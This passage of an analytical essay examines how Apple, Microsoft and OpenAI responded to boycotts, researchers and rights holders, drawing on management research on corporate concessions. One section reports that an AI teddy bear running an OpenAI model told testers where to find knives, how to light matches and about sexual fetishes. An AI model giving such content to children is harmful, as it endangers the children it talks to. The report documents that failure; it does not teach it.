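On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos bound for iCloud, its online storage, for known images of child sexual abuse. The tool would have used a system called NeuralHash to turn each photo into a short code called a hash, which the phone would have compared with the hashes of known abuse images. According to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022), if an account had enough matches, a person at Apple would have reviewed them and reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit that works with the police. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. It planned to launch the tool by the end of 2021.

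Critics included security researchers, politicians, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and some Apple employees. Many feared that governments would make Apple search for material other than child abuse images. Cryptographer Matthew Green warned that someone could frame an innocent person by sending them harmless-looking pictures designed to trigger a match, according to DW's *US: Apple delays rollout of iPhone child abuse scanning tool*.

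On 19 August a coalition of more than 90 groups (Balu and Nellis, 2021) wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, urging the company to abandon its plans (ACLU, 2021). The demand also covered a feature that would detect sexually explicit images in messages sent to or from children. EFF supporters also protested and delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures.

Apple first tried smaller concessions. It said that an independent auditor would check the database, that the images in it would come from child-safety organisations in several countries, and that the system would flag only accounts with about 30 or more matches. It also promised to refuse any government that wanted to use the system for spying. Gurman (2021) reported in *Apple delays launch of feature that would scan for child abuse images* that these offers didn't satisfy the critics because they objected to the scanning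 itself. An auditor could make the database more trustworthy, but the phone would still search its owner's photos.

Apple postponed the features on 3 September, 29 days after announcing them, and cited feedback from "customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others". The messaging feature launched in the United States that December. The photo scan never launched, and in December 2022 Apple said it had dropped the scan for good. The same day, it announced end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which lets users store photos that Apple cannot read. EFF had long asked for encrypted backups, so its supporters got more than they had asked for in the petition against scanning.

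The evidence that outside pressure caused the delay is strong. The delay came two weeks after the coalition's letter, Apple cited its critics, and no regulator had ordered anything. The final decision came after more than a year of silence, so other considerations may also have influenced it. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reproduces in full an August 2023 letter in which Apple said it could not scan photos without endangering users' security and privacy. Apple added, as critics had argued two years earlier, that a tool built to search for one kind of content could lead to searches for others.

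The costs also fit Apple's decision to drop the scan. Apple did not sell the scan as a product, so dropping it gave up little or no revenue. Keeping it was riskier, because Apple advertised its phones as private and was about to launch new ones. Gurman notes that Facebook, YouTube and Adobe already searched for abuse images on their services. Those companies had not built their brands on privacy to the same degree, and they did not search from inside the customer's phone. Apple dropped the scan, which had attracted the most criticism, but kept the messaging feature, for which the disruption cost was lower.

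In 2021, neither the cost of conceding nor the cost of holding out fully accounted for the reaction from the other side. In August 2023 a new child-protection group, the Heat Initiative, told Apple that it would campaign for the detection of abuse images on iCloud, and Apple refused in a letter that month. Baron and Diermeier's model would predict something like this campaign, since a company that has given way once looks responsive.

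Two people then sued Apple on behalf of a proposed class of victims, seeking $32.8 billion (iClarified, 2026, *Apple Wins Dismissal of $32.8 Billion iCloud CSAM Lawsuit*). A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 and barred the two from filing it again. She found that no existing law requires companies to look for child sexual abuse material (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*). West Virginia's attorney general had brought a separate suit in February (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*), which is still active in state court (Douglas, 2026, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*).

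Apple has kept to its decision so far, but the concession, which looked almost free in 2021, was still producing legal bills and bad publicity five years later. A company that estimates the cost of a concession only from lost sales will underestimate it if another group wants the feature it is giving up.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers with chips designed to run AI. The feature took a screenshot every few seconds, read the text in it and stored the results on the computer, so the owner could later search for anything that had appeared on screen. Microsoft planned to release it with the first of these computers on 18 June.

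Security researchers obtained early versions of Recall and found the stored text unprotected. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed how easily malicious software could copy months of someone's activity, and argued that Microsoft should withdraw and rework it before release. Alexander Hagenah published a tool, TotalRecall, that extracted the data automatically. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes the whole database as unencrypted and open to any app on the machine. Others objected to constant screenshots however well Microsoft protected them. Britain's data protection regulator said it was making enquiries.

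On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off by default, require users to prove their identity to open it, and encrypt its database. On 13 June it removed Recall from the launch and said that volunteers in its Windows testing programme would try the feature first. The Copilot+ PCs went on sale without Recall, and Microsoft released it to their owners in April 2025 after rebuilding its security.

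Microsoft paused the feature and then redesigned it, which closely matched what Beaumont had asked for but gave nothing to people who wanted no screenshots at all. The illustrative company similarly chose to restrict a feature and keep it. Adding encryption and an off switch would delay Microsoft by some months and lose it some users, while permanent withdrawal would have taken away a selling point for a new line of computers. Apple had no such middle option, because most of its critics would have rejected any version that scanned photos on the phone.

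The researchers deserve much of the credit for the redesign, since Microsoft fixed the weaknesses they had demonstrated. The decision to postpone is harder to attribute. In April 2024 a US government review board blamed Microsoft's poor security for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email, and the company's chief executive then told staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was answering questions about that failure in Congress on 13 June, the day the company postponed Recall. This political scrutiny made Microsoft unusually vulnerable to the researchers' criticism. With a better security record that spring, it might have released the version it announced on 7 June.

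The dispute continued after Recall returned. According to the BL:UF, the researcher who broke the original version broke the rebuilt one about a year after its release, using only an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that this was not a security bypass and that the feature was working as designed. Fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 computers could run Recall at that point, which limits both the danger and Microsoft's gain from the feature.

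Microsoft seems to be pursuing two approaches at once. In October 2026 it was testing an app that saves only what the user selects and does not record the screen, according to *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026). Some users disliked even a more limited alternative, judging by TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. Yet in November Microsoft apparently planned to roll out Recall itself more widely after some changes, according to the German report *Windows 11: Microsoft arbeitet an neuer Recall-Funktion* (2026).

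Competition may be part of the reason. According to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*, OpenAI has given ChatGPT a Mac feature called Computer History that remembers what users do and looks a lot like Recall. If such features become popular, Microsoft will lose more by giving up Recall than it would have in 2024, and it may face less criticism for keeping a feature that its rivals also offer.

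### Whether managers know these costs

Apple and Microsoft each announced a feature and retreated within a month, which is a problem for any theory that assumes firms calculate well. If the managers had foreseen the reaction, they would have announced something else or prepared people first. Green said Apple had not prepared people, while its software chief, Craig Federighi, was saying that people had misunderstood the plan. Managers also lack numbers nearly as precise as those in the illustrative calculation, since nobody at a company can know that a boycott has a 20 percent chance of costing 60 million dollars.

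Managers can also misjudge the cost of conceding, and for much longer. In *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, Wright argues that desegregating lunch counters, hotels and cinemas was extremely good for business in the American South. Nearly all the region's businesses had resisted it because they believed segregation was more profitable, even though they had a strong financial incentive to judge correctly.

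Some decision-makers don't act on costs even when they can see them. Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's theory on Northern Ireland's government in 1968, using cabinet papers. William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced high costs whether or not the government gave in to the civil rights movement, so by the theory he should have wavered. Craig resisted throughout, lost his post and went on resisting for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the theory has to include ideology and emotion. Craig was a politician, but founders who control their companies can also follow their convictions at some expense.

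The best reply is that the theory needs only rough estimates, which managers revise as they learn more. It predicts that a firm becomes more likely to concede as the cost of refusing rises or the cost of conceding falls, and that can be true even if every estimate is poor. Firms can also learn by announcing their plans. Apple and Microsoft both revealed their features before releasing them, saw the reaction and changed their plans while doing so still cost little. Wright's businesses are also less of an exception than they seem, because they acted on the costs they expected. A campaign could try to correct such expectations, for example by publicising a competitor that had made the change and kept its customers.

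That reply makes the theory hard to test, because if only perceived costs matter, a defender can explain any decision afterwards by saying that the managers must have seen the costs that way. To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the costs from evidence other than the decision. Cabinet papers made that possible for Northern Ireland, but AI companies rarely publish equivalent records. Outsiders can still check a few things in advance, such as whether a feature earns money, whether a cheaper version would satisfy its critics, and whether customers could easily leave. In August 2021 those facts would have suggested that Apple would drop the photo scan, and in May 2024 that Microsoft would redesign Recall.

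It is harder to rule out that Apple acted on conviction. Its managers may have come to believe that scanning people's photos was wrong, as their 2023 letter suggests. But Apple also sells its phones on the promise of privacy, so it had both moral and commercial reasons not to scan them. A company whose managers strongly believed in a feature that was losing them customers would be a better test of which mattered more.

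## Which companies give in: publicity, reputation and lost customers

A boycott can drive away a company's customers, damage its reputation, or do both. Management scholars who have studied hundreds of boycotts in the United States found that reputation matters more, although activists usually talk about the customers. They also found that a boycott can win a concession without reducing sales.

### Publicity and lost sales

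Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, tested whether a movement's influence depends partly on how vulnerable its target already is (*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, 2008). He studied boycotts of publicly traded companies that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, and coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen.

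King had expected an earlier fall in sales to have the same effect. It made no statistically significant difference, according to a summary by Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Managers seem to treat a boycott mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

According to the same summary, 53 of the 144 companies (37 percent) conceded. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), which covers 133 boycotts of 177 firms, reports a rate of about 25 percent. The rates may differ because one is a share of companies and the other is a share of boycotts, and one boycott can have several targets. Both figures probably overstate how often boycotts work, because the data leave out boycotts that no national newspaper mentioned. If there were as many unreported boycotts as reported ones,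 and all the unreported ones failed, a rate of 25 percent would drop to 12.5 percent.

Press coverage may be partly a result of a boycott's strength as well as a cause of its success, because reporters have more reason to follow a campaign that already worries the company.

Some activists boycott a company to damage its reputation, without expecting to reduce its sales. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) gives the example of the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group that boycotted Heinz's StarKist tuna because the fishing killed dolphins. Its executive director did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue. The group wanted people to think of Heinz as "the largest slaughterers of dolphins in the world" at a time when the company was trying to look caring and health-conscious.

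Campaigns struggle to change what shoppers buy. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that people who denounce a company in public may keep buying from it out of habit, and that others were never its customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for instance, already ate little fried chicken. More recently, accounting researcher Danye Wang used card payments and foot traffic in shops to study more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. According to University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, consumer campaigns rarely succeeded, and shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company.

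News coverage of a boycott can give the wrong idea of what is happening to sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin food company, praised President Trump, and Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters answered with a campaign to buy more Goya products. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* counts more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, of which 18 mentioned the counter-campaign. Yet the chief executive, who had an obvious interest in reporting a rise, claimed that sales had gone up by 1,000 percent.

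### Why admired companies attract more coverage

King measured two kinds of damage in a later article on the same period, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*. *Market disruption* is a fall in the target's share price, and *mediated disruption* is the attention a boycott attracts in the press. Announcing a boycott lowered the share price to an average of 0.46 percent below what King would have expected without it. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of $460 million. Larger companies lost more, and companies with spare cash lost less.

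The Kellogg School told the press that a boycotted company's share price fell by nearly 1 percent for each day of national coverage. But in the full results, with everything else at its average, another day of newspaper coverage was associated with a 0.37 percent rise. Each earlier article lowered that figure by about 0.63 percentage points, so investors began to mind when a boycott stayed in the news.

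Since coverage predicts concessions, campaigners also need to know what attracts it. King compared the number of articles that appeared after the first reports of each boycott:

| Feature of the boycott | Compared with | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor with 4,000 or more members | Informal group | More than 10 times as much |
| Sponsor with 400 to 3,999 members | Informal group | About 5 times |
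| Sponsor with 50 to 399 members | Informal group | Nearly 4 times |
| Celebrity endorsement | No endorsement | 3.9 times |
| Target in the top tier of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies | Unranked target | 4.4 times |

The estimates for the three sizes of sponsor overlap, so an established organisation clearly helps, but a bigger one may not help more.

Investors at first reacted little to boycotts of the most admired companies, but newspapers covered those boycotts the most. King advised such companies to concede early, before the coverage builds up. Many don't, because companies with strong reputations tend to feel safe and hold their position. Judging by these results, companies are most likely to give in when they are prominent enough to interest reporters and their reputation has recently begun to decline.

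### Who is asking, and for what

Outsiders often make requests without calling a boycott. Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, collected more than 600 actions on environmental issues by groups that did not trade with the firm, all in the United States between 1971 and 2003. They built on an older theory that managers pay attention to stakeholders who have power and a legitimate, urgent claim, but they judged a group's importance by what the firm did instead of what its managers thought. They also argued that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the group, the request and the firm together, so the same group can be strong in one dispute and weak in another. For example, the security researchers who broke Microsoft's Recall were well placed to demand encryption but had no special authority on whether anyone should want such a feature.

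*What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, appears to summarise this research. It reports that firms responded more to groups with more money and to requests on issues the public thought legitimate. Firms were also more likely to agree when a group pressed several companies at once, which fits the cost theory, in which a change costs a company less if its rivals make it too.

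King found that the most successful boycotts usually concentrate press attention on one well-known company, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both may be right, because a boycott depends on the press, and reporters can tell a simpler story about one company than about twelve. A group that doesn't need the press has less to gain from singling out one company. Environmental issues may also be a special case, since pollution rules often apply to a whole industry and companies are used to discussing them together.

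### Changing the subject

A company under pressure can also avoid the complaint and talk about something more flattering. McDonnell and King examined 221 cases from 1990 to 2005 in which a company faced a boycott. They counted the company's press releases about its good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before and the six months after each boycott. They did the same for 221 companies that were not facing a boycott but had a similar size, reputation and record of such press releases.

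The boycotted companies went from an average of 2.4 of these releases to 3.4, while the comparison group fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. None of the releases after a boycott mentioned it. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of good-conduct claims. The good works were no more generous than before, but companies publicised them more often.

Companies mostly did what they already knew how to do. A company outside *Fortune*'s ranking that had issued no such releases before the boycott had less than a 1 percent chance of issuing four or more afterwards, compared with nearly 70 percent for one that had already issued ten. Highly admired companies with a long record of such claims responded less than other companies with the same record, perhaps because their managers thought the earlier publicity would protect them.

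McDonnell and King collected only releases about good works, so their study can't show how often companies also answered their critics directly. Some did. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows with sex and violence, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". McDonnell and King also didn't measure whether the releases about good works improved the public's opinion of the companies. If a company issues more of them, campaigners can take that as a sign that it has noticed them, but not as a concession.

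### Whether repeated pressure makes a company more open

*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) follows 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. Activists called 210 boycotts against them, and 22.4 percent ended in a concession. The paper examines whether the boycotts that won no concession still made the company easier to influence the next time.

They argued that a company under repeated attack tries to protect its image, for example by publishing an annual report on social responsibility or making a board committee responsible for social issues. Critics then get information from the report, and the committee's members can expect blame if they ignore a problem. Nike is their main example. For years it resisted complaints about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. After protests at more than 40 universities that held contracts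 with the company, Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and began auditing its suppliers. It introduced a report and a committee in 2001.

To measure how open a company was, the researchers used its responses to shareholder proposals on social issues. A company can agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to leave it off the ballot. Suppose a company receives *V* proposals in a year, agrees to *P* and tries to exclude *N*. Its score is

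- *P(P − N) / V²* if it agreed to more than it tried to exclude
- *N(P − N) / V²* if it tried to exclude more than it agreed to
- 0 if the two numbers are equal

The score runs from −1, for a company that fought every proposal, to 1, for one that agreed to them all. A company that received four proposals, agreed to two, fought one and put one to a vote would score 0.125.

Each extra boycott or proposal was associated with about 16 percent higher odds that the company would publish its first report the following year, and about 26 percent higher odds that it would create its first committee. The evidence on reports is weak, because the estimate is less than twice its standard error. The researchers then compared 121 companies that had adopted a report or committee with 121 similar ones that had not. Over the next year, the adopters' scores improved by 0.23 relative to the others, and after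 four years the difference was still 0.21.

Most of the first year's difference came from the comparison group, whose scores fell by about 0.15, while the adopters' own scores rose by less than 0.1. So reports and committees may have done more to stop companies from becoming less receptive than to make them more receptive. Agreeing to a proposal also often takes little effort. In 194 cases shareholders had asked only for more disclosure, which is much easier to grant than withdrawing a product.

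The same data count against Baron and Diermeier's prediction that activists choose responsive targets. Companies with negative scores faced an average of 0.22 boycotts a year, compared with 0.08 for companies with positive scores. But the resistant companies were also larger and more often in the news, so activists may have chosen them for the publicity despite a lower chance of winning.

Between 2006 and 2014, only four of 1,181 shareholder proposals on social issues at the 250 largest US companies won a majority. The defeat of the Rekognition proposals at Amazon therefore does not show that the campaign was unusually weak.

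### How far this applies to AI companies

All of this research except Eesley and Lenox's concentrated on large, listed companies, and the study of 300 firms left out any founded after 1990, which would have excluded both Google and OpenAI. The boycotts also took place when a few national newspapers had much more control over which complaints the public heard.

Fast growth makes an AI company less sensitive to lost customers. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users and gains 1 percent a month. It would replace 2.5 million departing users in a little over a week, and its managers might never notice the boycott in their figures. A shrinking retailer that lost the same share of its customers would notice. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses are even less exposed to individual consumers who cancel subscriptions. Neither fast growth nor selling to businesses protects a company's reputation,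 and reputation was the stronger influence in King's data.

Ownership also affects how campaigners can put pressure on a company. A private company has no daily share price for a boycott to push down, and activists can't buy a few thousand dollars' worth of stock and put a proposal to its annual meeting. Some AI developers have only recently had public shareholders, so these tactics are new to them. Eesley and colleagues found that protests and boycotts are associated with more media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes are associated with investors seeing the company as riskier. Once a private developer lists its shares, campaigners who could previously reach it only through the press can appeal to its investors.

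AI companies also publish safety reports, and some have given committees responsibility for safety. If these work like the social responsibility reports and committees of the 1990s and 2000s, they could give later critics some leverage even where a company adopted them for show. But this extrapolates from older industries, where the effect was modest.

Companies may also learn to wait out boycotts. King suggested in 2017 that boycotts had become so frequent that the public could not follow any one for long, and that a target might do better to wait. In 2026, activists were calling for several overlapping boycotts of AI products. The broadest call came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) argues that the leading developers are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and that neither they nor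 the government have a serious plan for the risks. By King's account, a boycott of a whole technology is hard to win, because it has no single target for reporters to concentrate on and no company could end it by changing its own policy.

### QuitGPT

The organisers of QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, chose a much smaller target. They believe the most effective boycotts in history were "narrow and easy", according to Resist and Unsubscribe, a February 2026 campaign against several large technology companies. A ChatGPT user can switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, whereas the Montgomery bus boycott of the 1950s required people to walk to work for a year.

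QuitGPT's best-known complaint is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Resist and Unsubscribe also recommended the campaign because of political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI's alleged help to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, and another $25 million to a group that campaigns against AI regulation.

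OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon followed a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, during the dispute, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the Pentagon would accept essentially the same limits from OpenAI. Hours after the talks with Anthropic broke down, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Euronews (2026). Common Dreams quotes Altman as saying that the deal included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance" and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

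The boycott grew quickly over the following days. People covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with chalk graffiti against the deal, while the graffiti outside Anthropic's offices mostly praised its refusal.

### How many people left ChatGPT

QuitGPT soon announced a total of 2.5 million. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this combined people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. The count also drew on app usage data, according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. It could therefore include people who posted about the boycott but kept using ChatGPT, although some news outlets reported it as the number of people who had left. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up about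 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

By June the campaign was reporting that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. That count leaves out people who had only shared a post, so it doesn't show that 1.8 million had changed their minds. If all 700,000 had been paying 20 dollars a month and all had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 168 million dollars a year. The true loss was probably much smaller, since some will have used the free version and others will not have followed through.

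Better evidence that users were moving comes from Apple's App Store, where Anthropic's chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app. On 2 March, Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that the boycott was working. But the chart counts new downloads, and many people may have installed Claude while keeping ChatGPT. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had also been widely in the news, which would have brought it new users even without a boycott.

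The organisers thought OpenAI was unusually vulnerable to lost customers. They argued that it was losing market share and spending far more than it earned, that its users were mostly young and progressive, and that many did not know about the alternatives. Heavy losses do make a company less able to withstand a boycott, and King found that spare cash protected a target's share price. But losing a free user does not reduce OpenAI's subscription revenue, and it saves the company the cost of running the model for that user.

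### What OpenAI changed

Altman announced limits on surveillance and the use of force with the deal, before the boycott grew, so they were not a response to its growth. Open's *'QuitGPT'* reports that the backlash later prompted Altman to amend the terms of the contract. It is reasonable to give outside pressure some of the credit for the amendment, because it followed the backlash and changed the agreement that people were protesting about.

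Pressure from OpenAI's employees is the main rival explanation. Many had signed an open letter the week before in support of Anthropic's refusal. Fortune judged that some messages Altman and OpenAI posted that weekend were meant to calm staff. Experienced researchers are harder to replace than subscribers, and Anthropic was an obvious place for unhappy researchers to go. The same news angered employees and subscribers at the same time, so their influence is very hard to separate.

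The amendment at most restricted the deployment. OpenAI did not withdraw its models from the classified network, and outsiders have little chance of checking how the military uses them there. OpenAI also needed the Pentagon's consent to change the contract. The government had just told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so OpenAI's managers had a recent example of what could happen to a company that took a harder line.

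OpenAI defended the agreement in public, whereas the companies in McDonnell and King's study tended to change the subject. A press release about a charity would have done little to satisfy employees who wanted to know what the contract allowed.

QuitGPT was still urging people to leave ChatGPT in June, more than three months after the amendment (Caswell 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). New contract terms could not have settled all its complaints, because it also objected to Brockman's donations, which OpenAI had no power to take back. The organisers had also told supporters, "We can push OpenAI over the edge." By Baron and Diermeier's reasoning, a company that hears this has little reason to concede.

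King's findings explain QuitGPT's result better than the campaign's own theory of lost customers does. OpenAI changed the contract after a burst of bad publicity, when its measurable loss of users was a tiny share of the total. The campaign attracted coverage without the backing of a large, established organisation, which is usually needed, probably because the Pentagon dispute was already front-page news. In June OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public, which would let its critics follow its share price and attend its annual meeting.

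## Pressure through partners, suppliers and rights holders

Campaigners who can't move a company themselves sometimes try to get an organisation with more leverage to do it for them. OpenAI could lose thousands of ChatGPT users without much harm, because few of them provide anything it can't replace. A film studio whose characters people want to see in AI videos has more leverage, as does a developer whose model runs inside another company's product.

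*Secondary targeting* means pressing a firm's partner, supplier, customer or distributor to change what the firm does. The third party may be easier to persuade, either because it cares more about its reputation or because it earns less from the disputed product. But its decision matters to the firm only if the third party controls something the firm needs.

Suppose a model developer earns 100,000 dollars a year from a toy maker and sees a 1 percent chance that a scandal over the toy would cost the developer 20 million. The expected loss from keeping the customer is 200,000 dollars, twice the revenue, so the developer drops the toy maker. The toy maker might earn several million dollars from the toy, so it would have resisted the same critics for much longer.

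*Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2019) models an activist who chooses between two firms. If the firms are in different industries, the activist is likely to choose the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive about its reputation. It can therefore make sense to campaign against a well-known consumer brand when an obscure company in its supply chain does the harm. The same reasoning applies in AI, although there the famous company is often the supplier.

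If the two firms are in the same industry, the activist's choice depends on how closely they compete. When their products differ, the activist tends to pick the firm already more inclined to regulate itself, such as the market leader. When the products are nearly interchangeable, as in commodity industries, the activist picks the less inclined firm, probably because customers of a reformed firm could otherwise move to the unreformed one.

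### Sora 2 and the owners of characters and faces

Rights holders can pressure an AI company without a campaigner's help because they own something it needs. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions, along with an invitation-only app for sharing them. It had told Hollywood studios that their characters might appear in the videos unless the studios opted out, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Backtracks on Copyright Policy for Sora 2 After Wild Videos Appear* (2025).

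Opting out took a lot of work. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that OpenAI took requests through a copyright form but would not act on a single request covering all of a studio's works. Disney opted out, and users found they couldn't generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader. Many other characters remained available, and Cartoon Brew reports that clips of *South Park*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* quickly filled the app.

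Talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, complained about videos that copied its members' films and characters. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that owners could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News (2025)). They wanted OpenAI to ask permission first.

OpenAI changed its rules in stages:

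| Date | Fictional characters | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Available unless the owner opts out | Living people must opt in, but the app doesn't reliably enforce this |
| 3 October | Altman promises owners more control | No change |
| About 8 October | The app refuses many characters | No change |
| By 20 October | No further change | Stronger checks for performers; estates of dead people can ask for blocking |

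Three days after the launch, Altman promised that owners would be able to decide how people used their characters, "including not at all". He also said that OpenAI had to find a way to make money from the app and wanted to reward rights holders who took part. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that within a week the app's restrictions had become so strict that it was refusing some characters whose copyright had expired. Users who had enjoyed the first few days were furious.

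The actors got OpenAI to enforce its own rule, a smaller victory than some of the coverage suggested. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, had told SAG-AFTRA that users were making videos with his face and voice. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. MPR News said the company had announced the opt-in rule in response to such complaints, but according to the statement, it had been OpenAI's policy from the start.

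Dead people got less protection. Users had made outrageous videos of Michael Jackson, Stephen Hawking and others. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let the estates of historical figures ask it to remove or block videos of them, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*. This is still an opt-out, and if no one looks after a dead person's estate, there is no one to make the request.

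Strong evidence suggests that rights holders caused the October changes. OpenAI acted within days and largely did what they had asked, without an order from a court or regulator. Copyright law gave their complaints force, and eWeek points out that OpenAI was already fighting lawsuits over its training data and did not want more. Rights holders could also offer something few campaigners can, a license to use their characters. Disney later agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

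On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had dropped by 45 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Disney deal also ended, before any money changed hands. An OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the Sora team would keep working on simulated worlds for robotics research (Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the decision as part of an effort to simplify OpenAI's product range.

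The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* argues that OpenAI probably closed the app because it had too few users, since the company would hardly have closed one that was growing fast. Video also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI could use for more profitable business products. Altman had said at the launch that the company would drop the app if it didn't satisfy users.

So the permanent withdrawal of Sora was not a concession, though it could easily be mistaken for one because it followed protests. Disney, by then the rights holder most involved, lost a partnership because of it. The October limits may have contributed indirectly by making the app less fun, but viral apps often lose their users anyway, and nobody has separated the two effects. Civil society groups were still unhappy after the shutdown because people harmed by the videos had no way to get redress (Field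 (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

### A teddy bear and its AI supplier

Kumma is a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99. In November 2025 it ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it and found that it suggested where to find knives in the home and how to light matches, and that it explained sexual fetishes. The testers brought up sex themselves, but eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that they were surprised by "how quickly Kumma would take a single sexual topic" and add new ones.

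FoloToy withdrew Kumma and the rest of its AI toys. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was conducting an internal safety audit (CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025)). OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models at about the same time, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

PIRG clearly prompted both decisions. FoloToy told PIRG that it had suspended sales because of the concerns in the group's report, and OpenAI acted on behaviour that PIRG had documented. It is less clear how much OpenAI's decision added to the pressure on FoloToy. The company might have suspended sales anyway after national news stories about its bear discussing bondage. But to keep selling the bear, its main product, FoloToy would have had to replace the model inside it in the weeks before Christmas.

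OpenAI fits the description of a partner that is easier to influence than the toy maker itself. One small toy maker can't have brought OpenAI much revenue, while the story linked OpenAI's name to children and sex. Futurism's *Bear Market* also mentions, in its account of the toy, that OpenAI was facing claims that long conversations with ChatGPT had led to users' deaths.

FoloToy announced on 24 November that it was selling Kumma again, about a week after stopping. It said it had strengthened the toy's child protections, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*. The company did the audit itself, so parents had no independent confirmation of the result.

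OpenAI's suspension seems to have been just as short. Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on the website where Kumma's owners choose which AI model runs the toy. Particle News noted in *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* that neither company had confirmed that FoloToy had regained access, and that reports differed on which chatbot the bear was using. If OpenAI set any conditions, it didn't make them public.

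The pause also didn't address PIRG's complaint about data collection, since a better filter on what the bear can talk about doesn't stop it listening. Teresa Murray, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told NPR that AI toys might collect children's voices, names, dates of birth and favourite friends.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

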